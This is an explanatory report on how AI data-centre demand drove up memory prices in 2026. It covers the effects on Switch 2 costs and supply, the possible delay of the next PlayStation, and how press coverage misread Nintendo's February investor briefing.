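# Game consoles in the 2026 memory shortage: Switch 2 supply and the timing of the next PlayStation

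## How did AI data centres make console memory scarce?

In February 2026, Scientific American's *The AI boom is coming for the Switch 2* described how AI data centres were tightening the supply of memory chips for Nintendo's newest console. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Sony is considering holding back PlayStation 6 until 2028 or 2029*, Bloomberg reported the same month that Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation until 2028 or even 2029.

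The Switch 2 (released in June 2025) and Sony's current console, the PlayStation 5 (2020), both need DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM is fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and NAND flash is slower memory that keeps them. A handful of companies make nearly all the world's supply of both. Since 2025, operators of the data centres that train and run AI models have bought so much memory that prices have multiplied.

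A memory shortage can hurt a console maker in three ways, which press coverage often conflates. The maker may be unable to get enough chips and so build fewer consoles. It may get all the chips it wants, but at a price that reduces its profit or forces it to charge more. Or the higher console price may put off customers, so the maker needs fewer chips. Shipments fall in both the first and third cases, so a drop in shipments does not by itself prove that the maker couldn't get enough chips.

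### What memory does while a game runs

Consoles store installed games on NAND flash, either on an internal chip or on a memory card. Nintendo's game cards also contain NAND. Flash is too slow for the processor to work from directly, so the console copies the textures, models and sounds it needs into DRAM when a player starts a game or enters a new area.

DRAM stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the system has to refresh it constantly. But DRAM gives the processor and graphics chip quick access to the data they need next, which Scientific American lists as lighting, character positions, animation timing and collisions. At 60 frames a second, a console has under 17 milliseconds to read this data and produce a picture. If the DRAM is too small, developers have to cut detail, and if it is too slow, the graphics chip sits idle.

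Makers build several types of DRAM around the same basic storage cell:

- DDR4 and DDR5 are the ordinary types for PCs and servers. Servers take them as plug-in modules called RDIMMs.
- LPDDR5X is a low-power type for phones and handhelds. The Switch 2 has 12 gigabytes of it.
- GDDR runs its connections at very high speed to feed a graphics chip, at a cost in power that a console plugged into the wall can afford. The PlayStation 5 and the current Xbox consoles use the GDDR6 generation.
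- HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of DRAM chips joined by tiny vertical channels through the silicon. It sits right beside an AI processor.

No current console contains HBM. Consoles feel the demand for it because of how factories make memory.

### The competition for wafers

In an AI server, the processors that run the models use HBM, while the central processors that schedule the work and move data use ordinary server DRAM. As AI companies moved from training models to running them for customers, they also began to make heavy use of general-purpose servers. *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm whose price surveys the industry follows, reports that cloud companies are buying HBM, server modules of many capacities, and LPDDR5X. The Switch 2 also uses LPDDR5X, so data centres now compete directly with Nintendo for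 that type of memory.

All these types start on wafers, thin discs of silicon on which a factory prints hundreds of chips. A factory can process only so many wafers a month, and HBM uses more of them per gigabyte, because its chips need room for the vertical channels and a single bad layer can spoil a stack. Micron, the third-largest DRAM maker, told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, then its newest HBM, used about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits. By that measure, each gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Micron expected a higher ratio for the next generation, HBM4.

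Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, going by the shares in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). These three companies therefore decide where most of the wafers go, and they send them to the most profitable products. In September 2025 they were already putting their most advanced capacity into HBM and high-end server DRAM, at the expense of PCs, phones and consumer devices, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025).

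HBM's higher profits, the usual explanation for the shortage, are at best half the explanation for 2026. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that plain DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026, and later prices support this. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost large buyers about $52 in October 2026, or $3.25 a gigabit, according to 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) relays TrendForce's range of $3 to $5.50 a gigabit for HBM4 in 2027. If HBM4 takes three times as much wafer area per gigabit, it would have to sell for nearly $10 a gigabit to earn as much per wafer as DDR5, before the extra cost of stacking. Consoles are therefore competing for memory with ordinary servers at least as much as with AI accelerators, and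 a fall in HBM orders alone would not necessarily free much memory for them.

Cloud companies can also outbid almost any other buyer. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending for 2026. TrendForce found that when these companies accepted higher prices early in the year, other customers had to do the same to secure supply.

Of the types of memory used in consoles, GDDR seems to be the worst affected. In March, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) noted that high memory prices were weakening demand for notebooks and gaming devices, yet GDDR prices were still rising because makers gave it so little capacity. The same thing happened in the summer, when notebook makers bought less GDDR6 and suppliers moved production to other products. By October, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026),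 a Taiwanese report on TrendForce's research, said suppliers were steadily cutting GDDR6 output and leaving the market. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox may therefore face a shortage of parts as well as higher prices.

Flash storage also became scarce for a while. The Switch 2 stores games on 256 gigabytes of UFS, a kind of built-in flash that phones also use. UFS shares production capacity with the large drives that data centres buy, but earns makers much less. In the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce judged supply of UFS and the older eMMC to be the tightest of any flash product. By July, supply had become relatively more abundant because phone makers had cut their orders, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

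More factories would ease the shortage, but they take years to build and equip. Samsung made the same point to investors in October, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) on the Korean site iNews24. Until new factories are ready, memory makers can mostly just choose which customers go short.

### Contract prices and spot prices

Large buyers such as console makers negotiate a contract price with a memory maker, usually by the month or quarter, while traders and smaller firms pay the spot price for immediate delivery. The standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs had an average contract price of $27.50 in October 2026, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), while its spot price on 27 November, even after a small fall, was $42.71. Because the two prices can differ this much, spot prices are a poor guide to what Nintendo or Sony paid in the same month.

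A company that has fixed its price for longer is affected later when prices rise. A buyer who agreed a price in September 2025 to run until the end of March 2026 would have paid none of the increase until April, even though the price of new contracts nearly tripled over those two quarters, going by TrendForce's forecasts. Holding chips and finished consoles in stock adds to the delay, because the cost of the memory reaches the maker's accounts only when it sells the console. What Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, told investors in February fits this pattern. He reported no significant effect on hardware profitability from October to December 2025 and expected none in the next quarter, but warned of pressure on profits if high prices lasted. A fall in prices would also take time to reach a console's cost.

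The biggest customers have gone further and signed multi-year agreements that limit how much their prices can rise. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecast that, from the third quarter of 2026, the burden of price increases would shift to customers without such agreements and to extra volumes that customers with agreements bought outside them. By December, price ceilings covered nearly half of purchases, according to Evertiq. The ceilings slow the average price rise, but buyers without them bear more of it.

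### Prices from late 2025 to November 2026

The most complete public record of memory contract prices is TrendForce's series of quarterly forecasts. They cover NAND flash as a whole and "conventional" DRAM, which means all DRAM except HBM. The forecasts are averages across many products and customers, and no console maker publishes what it pays for memory.

Over the winter, memory prices rose much faster than forecast. TrendForce first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025. It raised that forecast to 18–23% in October, and to 45–50% by late November, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). For the next quarter, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* initially forecast rises of 55–60% for DRAM and 33–38% for NAND. TrendForce's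 *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised both forecasts on 2 February, the day before Furukawa spoke. Later forecasts changed much less, although TrendForce did lower one for NAND. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gave a rise of 15–20% for the last quarter of 2026, which TrendForce had cut to 8–13% by the end of November.

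| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, contract price against previous quarter | NAND flash, contract price against previous quarter | Latest forecast from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | no figure | SemiMedia, November 2025 |
| January–March 2026 | +90–95% | +55–60% | TrendForce, February 2026 |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% | TrendForce, March 2026 |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% | TrendForce, July 2026 |
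| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | +8–13% | Evertiq (DRAM), December 2026; 권 (NAND), November 2026 |

Multiplied together, the DRAM forecasts imply that the average contract price at the end of 2026 will be 5 to 6.5 times its level in the third quarter of 2025. As a rough check, global DRAM revenue rose 3.6-fold, from $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the price forecasts for those three quarters multiply out to a factor of 3.4 to 3.8. Very little of the revenue growth came from selling more chips. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported that Counterpoint, another research firm, found DRAM revenue up 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%.

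东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives different figures, with DRAM contract prices rising about 80%, 40% and 20% for the second, third and fourth quarters of 2026. It attributes them to TrendForce, which was itself citing other reports. These figures are hard to reconcile with DRAM revenue, which roughly doubled between the first quarter and the third, because rises of 80% and then 40% would have multiplied prices by two and a half. TrendForce's own survey figures fit the revenue better.

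Mobile DRAM prices are the closest match for the Switch 2's memory. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the average contract price of LPDDR5X rose 78–83% in the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* projected a further 8–13% rise for mobile DRAM in general. Together, these increases would roughly double the price in six months, on top of any rise over the winter. These are prices for phone makers, and Nintendo's terms may differ.

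By November, DRAM and NAND prices had begun to diverge. The contract price of DDR4 for PCs rose for an eighth month to another record, but more slowly because PC sales were poor, according to 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). The contract price of a common 128-gigabit NAND chip for memory cards and USB drives fell 8% to $28.20, its first drop in 23 months, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). Spot prices for NAND had already fallen by about 20%. Prices fell partly because some buyers of that chip had switched to other types of flash and Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders for data-centre drives.

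DRAM can remain hard to get even as its price rises more slowly. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said in late October that they expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. TrendForce, by contrast, expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as makers add capacity. Both forecasts can be true only if the cuts fall on customers outside the data centres, such as console makers.

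## Why do memory prices hit consoles so hard?

Rising memory prices hurt console makers more than phone and PC makers mainly because console makers have fewer ways to respond. All of them buy memory from the same few companies, and all face higher costs. In late 2025 TrendForce expected the total cost of a console's parts to rise 15–17% between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Rising memory prices force console makers to rethink pricing* (2025). For phones, TrendForce estimated a rise of 8–10% in 2025 and at least 5–7% more in 2026, according to EMSNow's *Rising Memory Prices Weigh on Consumer Markets*. Together, the two phone increases are about as large as the console increase.

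### A fixed amount of memory

Developers write console games for fixed hardware. Every Switch 2 has the same 12 gigabytes of DRAM, so a studio can plan its game around whatever the system software leaves free. If Nintendo released a cheaper version with 8 gigabytes, some existing games would not run on it until studios reworked them. Console makers therefore keep at least the original amount of memory for as long as a console is on sale, often seven years or more. They can add memory in a later model, as Sony did in 2024 with the PS5 Pro, a faster PlayStation 5 that has 2 gigabytes of DDR5 in addition to the original's 16 gigabytes of GDDR6.

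The type of memory is just as hard to change, because the console's main chip contains circuits designed for that type. If GDDR6 runs short, Sony can't use LPDDR5X instead.

A phone maker sells several models at once and replaces them about every year. When memory becomes expensive, the company can put less in the next model or make fewer of the cheap phones that earn the least. TrendForce expected phone brands to make a smaller share of low-end models and raise prices across the range. PC makers sell the same laptop with different amounts of memory, and PC software has to run on all of those versions.

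Console makers have a little more freedom with storage, because players can add their own. Nick McKay, an analyst at Freedom Capital Markets, suggested in January 2026 that Nintendo could reduce the Switch 2's built-in storage and leave customers to buy memory cards, according to The Star's *Nintendo Switch 2's strength threatened by memory 'horror show'*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article. Scientific American also listed quiet changes to specifications as an option for device makers. But reducing storage would not lower the cost of the console's 12 gigabytes of DRAM, the part whose price was rising fastest.

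### One price that everyone knows

Nintendo launched the Switch 2 in the United States at $449.99, its highest price for a console. To pass on the cost of memory, it has to announce a price increase on the same machine. A phone maker can set a new price when it launches a new model, and a PC maker can charge more for the versions with the most memory. McKay thought Nintendo might regret going above $500.

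An analyst quoted in the December 2025 article *Video Gamemakers Struggle with High Memory Costs* expected console prices to rise another 10–15% over the next year or two and PC prices to rise by as much as 30%. PC buyers would then bear more of the increase, although part of the gap may reflect how much memory a PC contains. Large PC makers also have some choice about how much of the cost to pass on. According to I-Connect007's *Revises Down 2026 Global Notebook Shipments to a 5.4% YoY Decline*, TrendForce thought Lenovo, the biggest notebook maker, might have to raise its list prices but could use its scale to limit the increases.

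Consoles used to get cheaper as they aged. Sony launched the PlayStation 4 at $400 in 2013 and sold a slimmer version for $300 three years later, according to TechRadar's *Every price rise this generation has been a test* (2026). Rhys Elliott of the research firm Alinea Analytics told TechRadar that enthusiasts paid full price at launch, while families and players on tighter budgets waited for a lower one. Cheaper chips and memory helped pay for those cuts. TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge Squeezes Game Console Margins; 2026 Shipment Forecast Revised Downward* (2025) called this the "price-for-volume" strategy and said console makers might have to abandon it. Expensive memory can therefore reduce a console's sales even if its price never rises, because some customers are waiting for a cut that doesn't come.

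The weak yen also hurts Nintendo in Japan, where it sells a Japanese-language version of the console for 49,980 yen, about $320. Nintendo buys most of its hardware parts in dollars, so the weak yen raises their cost on top of the rise in memory prices. Furukawa told investors on 3 February that better-than-expected console sales in Japan would reduce profit at the current exchange rate (*Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026*, 2026).

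### Thin hardware margins, repaid by games

A console maker can sell the machine at a small profit, or even a loss, because buyers go on to pay for games and subscriptions. In the year to March 2026, Sony's games business had sales of 4.57 trillion yen, of which about 1.39 trillion came from "hardware and other", according to Envalith, a site that summarises company accounts. The other 70% or so came from games, add-ons and online services. Phone and PC makers usually have to earn most of their profit on the device itself.

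This model works best when parts get cheaper, because the maker launches a console near cost and counts on a wider margin in later years. When memory prices rise instead, the newest console has the smallest margin to absorb the increase. Pelham Smithers, a British analyst of games companies, told Bloomberg in January that the Switch 2 was "basically sold at cost" and might even lose money. He thought Sony had "more leeway" with the PlayStation 5, which was older and already earned a solid margin.

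The original Switch had a wider gap between cost and price. The research firm IHS took one apart and put its total cost at $197.33, against a price of $299.99, according to Electronics360's *Teardown* (2017). That left about $103 for retailers, distribution and Nintendo's own profit. If the Switch 2 costs about $400 to build, as one analyst estimates, its launch price left only about $50.

A console's age also affects how badly its maker needs new customers. Sony has sold more than 95 million PlayStation 5s. Its chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, called the timing of the shortage "lucky" in August because Sony no longer needed to sell the console aggressively and could concentrate on earning more from existing players, according to Push Square's *We Don't Need to Aggressively Sell the Console* (2026). Nintendo had sold 17.4 million Switch 2s by the end of 2025. Furukawa told investors that the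 console's second and third years were very important because having more consoles in players' hands would let Nintendo sell many more games. A price rise in those years therefore puts future game sales at risk as well as console sales.

Console makers can also offset higher hardware costs with income from games, which most PC makers lack. *How a surge in memory prices will affect the game industry* (2026), a commentary with estimates from the research firm Omdia, describes console makers as "best-placed to offset hardware inflation". They seem reluctant to use that advantage fully. Sony told investors that it could not realistically absorb every increase in component costs and did not intend to sell hardware "at significant losses", according to *PlayStation Says It's Unrealistic For Them To Absorb All Of PS6's Component Costs* (Parreno, 2026). Furukawa said that Nintendo tries as far as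 possible to avoid selling consoles at a loss, but looks at profitability worldwide, which leaves room for a loss on the Japanese version if other regions make up for it.

### Where the cost estimates come from

News reports get their figures for consoles' memory costs and margins from analysts. Many articles repeat these figures without saying how old they are or what they include.

In early December 2025, TrendForce estimated that memory would make up 21–23% of the Switch 2's hardware cost in 2026. The public release, which followed a report for paying clients titled *Memory Price Surge Cuts Console Forecast* (2025), gives no dollar amounts. In a table that Evertiq reproduced, DRAM and storage together make up 23% of the Switch 2's parts cost in the third quarter of 2026, 36% of the PS5 Pro's and 42% of the Xbox Series X's. The PlayStation and Xbox in the table both have 2 terabytes of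 storage, more than the standard models, so the share for an ordinary PlayStation 5 is probably lower.

In November 2026, TechRadar was still putting memory at 23–42% of a console's parts cost, compared with about 15% historically. By then the range was probably too low. If the Switch 2's parts cost $100 in early 2025, the 15% rise that TrendForce expected would bring them to $115 in the third quarter of 2026. Memory at 23% of that would cost about $26.50. If memory caused the whole $15 rise, it had cost $11.50 before, so the forecast implied that its price would rise to about 2.3 times its earlier level. TrendForce's later forecasts imply that the contract price of conventional DRAM rose about fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If Nintendo's memory prices rose by anything like that much, memory's share is well above 23%.

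According to two other widely repeated figures, the price of the Switch 2's 12 gigabytes of DRAM rose 41% in the last quarter of 2025 and the price of its storage rose nearly 8%. Both figures go back at least to a Bloomberg article of 10 December 2025. Savov and French, in *Nintendo sheds US$14 bil value after chip squeeze fears grow*, credit them to TrendForce and describe the 41% as an increase in what Nintendo has to pay. The 41% is more likely the rise in the market price of that kind of module, which would fit Furukawa's report of no significant effect on profits in that quarter.

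The $23 margin is harder to trace. Notebookcheck's *Nintendo could lose up to $50 per Switch 2 sale*, published on 3 February 2026, took it from Japanese coverage, including an article in the newspaper Nikkei. Notebookcheck attributes the figure to an unnamed analyst at "USB Securities", apparently a typo for UBS Securities, and doesn't explain the method. The analyst expected the console's memory cost to rise from $46 to $120, turning a gross margin of $23 into a loss of $35 to $50 before the end of 2026. An extra $74 alone would produce a loss of $51, so the $35 estimate must include savings of about $16 elsewhere.

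The starting cost of $46 is plausible, since it is 11.5% of the cost of a console that takes $400 to build, the same share as in the calculation from TrendForce's forecast. The rise to $120 now looks too small for a company paying market prices. Memory chip prices doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to The American Bazaar, and LPDDR5X prices rose further in the second quarter. Together, these increases would have raised $46 to about $165.

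The $400 build cost comes from Hideki Yasuda, an analyst at the Japanese broker Toyo Securities, and predates the shortage. Insider Gaming's *Nintendo Could Be Selling Switch 2 Consoles 'At a Loss'* reported it, citing Bloomberg, around the time the United States imposed new tariffs in April 2025. Yasuda already expected Nintendo to lose money on American sales under a 10% tariff, which is hard to reconcile with a $23 margin unless other regions earned more. In March 2026 he still put the cost at about $400, with roughly $300 for chips and over $80 for the battery and casing, according to Automaton's *The Switch 2's cheaper, Japan-only model may be generating loss of $160*.

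Yasuda assumed that Nintendo sells the Japanese-language version to retailers for about 41,000 yen, and estimated that it loses about 25,000 yen, or $160, on each one. Those two numbers imply a build cost of more than $420, so his figures are only approximate. He also said that Japanese customers buy fewer games per console than Americans and Europeans do, so Nintendo takes longer to recover the loss.

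These estimates range from a small loss to a small profit for Nintendo on each Switch 2 before memory became expensive. Bloomberg's *Nintendo's Profit Disappoints Even as Memory Prices Climb* (2026) called the margin "razor-thin".

### An illustrative break-even

Even a modest rise in memory prices can wipe out such a margin. Suppose a console costs $400 to build, memory makes up $88 (22%) of that, and the maker earns $23 on each one. A 26% rise in memory prices would add about $23 to the cost and eliminate the profit. If memory prices doubled, the cost would rise by $88 and the maker would lose $65 on each console. This example combines estimates from different analysts and does not describe Nintendo's actual costs.

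The result depends heavily on the starting cost of memory. TrendForce's forecast of 21–23% already included a large price rise, so $88 may be too high a starting point. The table repeats the calculation with the $46 that Notebookcheck reported. Its last row uses the 2.6-fold increase implied by a rise from $46 to $120.

| Change in memory prices | Memory costs $88 at the start | Memory costs $46 at the start |
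|---|---|---|
| Rise that wipes out a $23 margin | 26% | 50% |
| Prices double | loss of $65 | loss of $23 |
| Prices rise 2.6-fold | loss of $118 | loss of $51 |

Even with the lower starting cost, a doubling turns the profit into a loss. Nathan Naidu of Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in January that Nintendo might have to raise the price of the Switch 2 by 15% to recover the extra cost. That is about $67 on a $450 console, close to the $74 increase in memory costs that Notebookcheck reported.

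With memory at $88 per console, a doubling in its price would add $880 million to the cost of ten million consoles. Nintendo was forecasting a company-wide operating profit of 370 billion yen, about $2.4 billion, for the year to March 2026, according to Reuters' *Nintendo posts quarterly profit rise, sees no major hit*. Profits from games could cover the added cost, but it would equal more than a third of that forecast.

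### Contracts, stocks and mass production

The example leaves out the delay from contracts and inventories, which Elliott puts at two to four quarters. Companies such as Sony typically secure some of their stock years in advance, according to *Video Gamemakers Struggle with High Memory Costs*.

Furukawa credited long-term discussions with suppliers for the small effect on Nintendo's results up to February. He spoke of securing stable supplies but did not say that Nintendo had fixed the price of its memory, and a contract can guarantee supply without guaranteeing the price. *Sony says it has secured enough ram for all the PS5s* (Dent, 2026) reports that in July Sony had enough memory for all the PlayStation 5s it expected to sell this year, but this does not mean that Sony had fixed the price either.

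Nintendo also had more parts and finished consoles in stock than usual. An investor asked whether it had stocked up on components to get ahead of rising prices, and Furukawa said it had expanded production for the launch and the holiday season. Its protection from higher prices may have been partly luck. He expected the stock and the consoles already in production to prevent any immediate effect from higher prices in the fiscal year that began in April 2026.

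Mass production should lower some of the other costs. Furukawa said that hardware generally becomes more profitable as volumes grow, and that Nintendo wanted to cut the cost of the Switch 2 this way. The savings would have to be large to offset the rise in memory prices. In the example with memory at $88, the $312 cost of everything else in the console would have to fall by 21% for the console to break even if memory prices doubled. Such savings are harder to find than they used to be, because advanced processors have also become more expensive to make.

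Analysts disagreed about Nintendo largely because they gave these protections different weight. In late January, Smithers said the company faced "an absolute horror show on the cost of building a console" unless memory prices fell sharply. Shortly before the February results, Atul Goyal of the investment bank Jefferies wrote that large inventories and long-term contracts would protect Nintendo for several quarters, and that it was better placed than its competitors. Both could be right, since Smithers was describing the cost of new memory and Goyal how long Nintendo could put off paying it. Yasuda also expected supply contracts to protect Nintendo in the year to March 2027, according to Notebookcheck.

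Minami Munakata of Goldman Sachs thought fears of a loss on the Switch 2 were overdone, and noted Nintendo's policy of not selling hardware at a loss. The policy is weak evidence for that view because it doesn't make memory cheaper. Once its memory contracts and stocks ran out, Nintendo could keep to the policy only by finding savings elsewhere or charging more.

By May, Nintendo expected components and tariffs to add about 100 billion yen to its costs in the year to March 2027, according to The American Bazaar. The protection Goyal described would not last the whole year.

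## Did Nintendo warn that it could run short of Switch 2 consoles?

Nintendo did not warn of a Switch 2 shortage when it presented its results on 3 February 2026. Furukawa told investors that high memory prices could reduce profit on the console if they lasted, but that he did not expect a lack of parts to hold back production. Press reports of the briefing mostly covered his comment about profit and left out the one about production.

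### What Furukawa told investors

Investors asked ten questions at the briefing, four of them about memory. Nintendo later published an English translation of the exchange, which it edited to make it easier to read.

The first question was about hardware profits and whether Nintendo might change the console's price. Besides giving his warning about profits, Furukawa said that Nintendo had made no decision on the price and would weigh the installed base, sales trends and the state of the market as well as profit. (It did raise the price later in the year.)

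In question 4, an investor asked whether Nintendo would put expanding the installed base ahead of its profit on each console. Furukawa admitted that memory prices were rising faster than the company had expected, but thought it wrong to be "excessively influenced by short-term trends". He didn't choose outright between the two goals, but stressed how much a larger installed base would help game sales. Neither he nor the investor raised the possibility of Nintendo being unable to build enough consoles to expand the installed base.

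Question 5 was about when higher memory prices would affect Nintendo's results. Furukawa expected the company's inventory to delay the effect, and promised to say more about the year to March 2027 at the next results announcement.

Supply came up directly only in question 6, from the investor who asked about stockpiling. The investor also asked whether Nintendo could secure more parts before its contract prices changed, and Furukawa didn't answer that. But he said that for the next fiscal year and beyond, "we do not anticipate constraints in our production plans due to insufficient supply".

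This contradicts the claim that Nintendo warned of a shortage, but Furukawa ruled out only an unexpected shortfall against the production plan. He did not say how many consoles the plan covered, and investors could not tell because Nintendo had not yet published a sales forecast for the year to March 2027. A company that expects expensive memory can plan to build fewer consoles and then get every chip it needs. Nintendo still reported having enough memory in November, according to My Nintendo News' *Nintendo not considering Switch 2 price increase* (2026), although sales had fallen by then.

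### Where the supply claim came from

No original source has been found for the claim that Nintendo itself warned of limited supply. The closest match is the Scientific American article from the week of the briefing. A copy on the news aggregator Briefly is headlined *The AI data center boom could cause a Nintendo Switch 2 memory shortage*, which differs from the headline now on the magazine's site. The article's web address contains the same words about a shortage, so the copy's headline probably came from the magazine.

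The article gave little support to that headline. Scientific American described the tightening supply itself, and the only warning it attributed to Furukawa was about profitability. It offered no evidence about Nintendo's contracts or production, and didn't mention his answer on supply. A reader who saw the headline and then Furukawa's name could easily conclude that he had predicted a shortage.

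Another possible source of the claim that Nintendo warned of a shortage is a mid-February Bloomberg article, *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (Mochizuki, 2026). It reported that Tesla, Apple and a dozen other large companies had signalled that a DRAM shortage would constrain production. Further down, it covered Sony's possible delay of the next PlayStation and said that Nintendo was considering a price rise for the Switch 2, citing people familiar with its plans. Nintendo did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Someone summarising the article could have mistakenly attributed the production warning to Nintendo, but there is no proof that this happened.

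Similar confusion between memory costs and console shortages had appeared before the briefing. In December 2025, TweakTown's *Nintendo paying 41% more for RAM chips used in Switch 2* covered a report about the cost of memory but added that there could be "production disruptions" in 2026. The Bloomberg article that The Star reprinted on 30 January referred to a "supply crunch", but the danger it described was a higher console price. Smithers, the analyst who feared a "horror show" on costs, told Bloomberg, "They're selling tons of consoles now – that's not the problem".

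Articles published after the results also referred to the memory shortage. According to MEXC's *Nintendo shares slide after revenue miss as memory chip costs pressure outlook* (2026), which the cryptocurrency exchange reposted from the finance site Invezz, Nintendo had "flagged mounting headwinds from an unprecedented shortage of memory chips". Furukawa's statements later in the article are about profitability and his efforts to secure stable supplies. Rallies' *Nintendo Shares Drop Over 10% After 806bn Yen Revenue Miss and Memory Shortage* mentioned the shortage in its headline, but its text was about the risk to margins.

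These headlines are misleading but not exactly false, because there was a memory shortage. Most readers who see "memory shortage" next to "Switch 2" will think the console will be hard to find, but Nintendo was describing higher costs. In a shortage, some buyers still get all their chips but pay more for them.

It was still reasonable to worry about supply in February. A manager at a laptop maker told Bloomberg that Samsung had begun reviewing its memory contracts about once a quarter instead of once a year, which would make long-term arrangements less secure. Several Chinese phone makers were cutting their shipment targets for 2026, and one of them, Oppo, had cut its forecast by as much as 20%, according to Chinese press reports that Mochizuki cited. If Nintendo's suppliers had treated it the same way, it might have run short too. Furukawa's answer is evidence that Nintendo did not expect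 this, and nobody has produced a document or a named source showing otherwise.

### Consoles in shops and warehouses

Nintendo did not appear to be short of consoles at the end of 2025. It had shipped 17.37 million Switch 2s since the launch in June, including 7.01 million between October and December, according to Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2026). It kept its forecast of 19 million for the year to March 2026, so it needed to ship only another 1.63 million between January and March.

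The shipments count consoles that Nintendo delivered to retailers, known as sell-in. Customers had bought about 15 million consoles, known as sell-through, by the fourth week of December. The difference is nearly 2.4 million consoles, although some of those would have sold in the last days of the month. An investor asked whether shops were holding more unsold consoles than in previous years, and whether this was why Nintendo hadn't raised its forecast. Furukawa replied that stocks in the market were at an appropriate level and included consoles for the new year sales season. He said Nintendo had deliberately shipped more than normal to avoid running out during the console's first holiday season.

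In February, investors asked Nintendo whether it had shipped too many consoles. Furukawa also confirmed that sales outside Japan had been somewhat weaker than expected, a sign of softer demand, which extra memory would not have fixed.

Japan was the exception, as the Switch 2 had been hard to find there since its launch and many shops sold it by lottery. In an interview published by the newspaper Kyoto Shimbun on 9 January, Furukawa said that supply had become more stable around the world and that "Japan is the only one that is a little behind". In *Memory price surge spares Nintendo's Switch 2 so far*, an article for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, Wang reported that Furukawa expected extra production for the holiday season to gradually improve supply in Japan.

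The memory shortage probably didn't cause the Japanese console shortage, which began in June 2025, months before memory prices rose most steeply, and eased as memory became more expensive. In July Furukawa said some shops had begun selling the console without a lottery. By November he said supply was improving, though customers still couldn't buy one whenever they wanted. Demand in Japan was also unusually strong. Furukawa credited new Pokémon and Kirby games for holiday demand, and the Japanese-language version was much cheaper than the console sold in the United States. Nintendo shipped 4.78 million Switch 2s to Japan by the end of December, more than a quarter of its worldwide shipments.

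He was asked about memory in the same interview, and again treated it as a matter of cost. *Nintendo is monitoring high RAM prices and tariff impacts very closely*, a Video Games Chronicle article that relies on a machine translation, quotes him as calling the memory market "very volatile" but with "no immediate impact on earnings". He said Nintendo bought its parts according to medium- and long-term plans, and he declined to discuss a price rise because the question was hypothetical. He was more forthcoming about American tariffs, saying that Nintendo's basic policy was to pass the cost on in its prices as far as possible, and not only in the United States, although it had to consider how important this period was for winning customers to the new console.

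The inventory that caught the investor's attention in February was worth 410.2 billion yen at the end of December 2025, according to Nintendo's *Consolidated Financial Highlights* (2026). It had been worth 326.5 billion yen a year earlier, according to Nintendo's *Consolidated Financial Highlights* (2025), so it had grown by about 26%. At the end of December 2023, before Nintendo built up stock for the new console, the figure was 173.6 billion yen, according to its *Consolidated Results for the Nine Months Ended December 31, 2022 and 2023* (2024).

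But inventory had been higher still in March 2025, at 486.4 billion yen, when Nintendo was preparing for the June launch and memory was not yet scarce. This supports Furukawa's explanation that the stock came from the launch and the holiday season. Nintendo doesn't separate parts from finished products in these accounts, so it could still have stockpiled some memory in the autumn.

The total gives a rough idea of how long the stock could protect Nintendo from the shortage. If all of it had been finished Switch 2s that cost about $400 each to build, Nintendo would have had around 6.5 million consoles, a third of the 19 million it planned to ship that year. The real number must have been lower, since the total also covers other products. A stock of memory chips alone could last longer than these figures suggest, because memory was only a small part of each console's cost.

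### Why the shares fell

Nintendo published its results after the Tokyo stock market closed on 3 February. The next day its shares fell about 11%, to 8,973 yen, according to 80 Level's *nintendo stock drops 11 following financial report*. It was their biggest fall in 18 months. Investors had several reasons to sell besides Furukawa's warning about memory costs, but Scientific American makes the warning look like the cause by mentioning the fall immediately after it.

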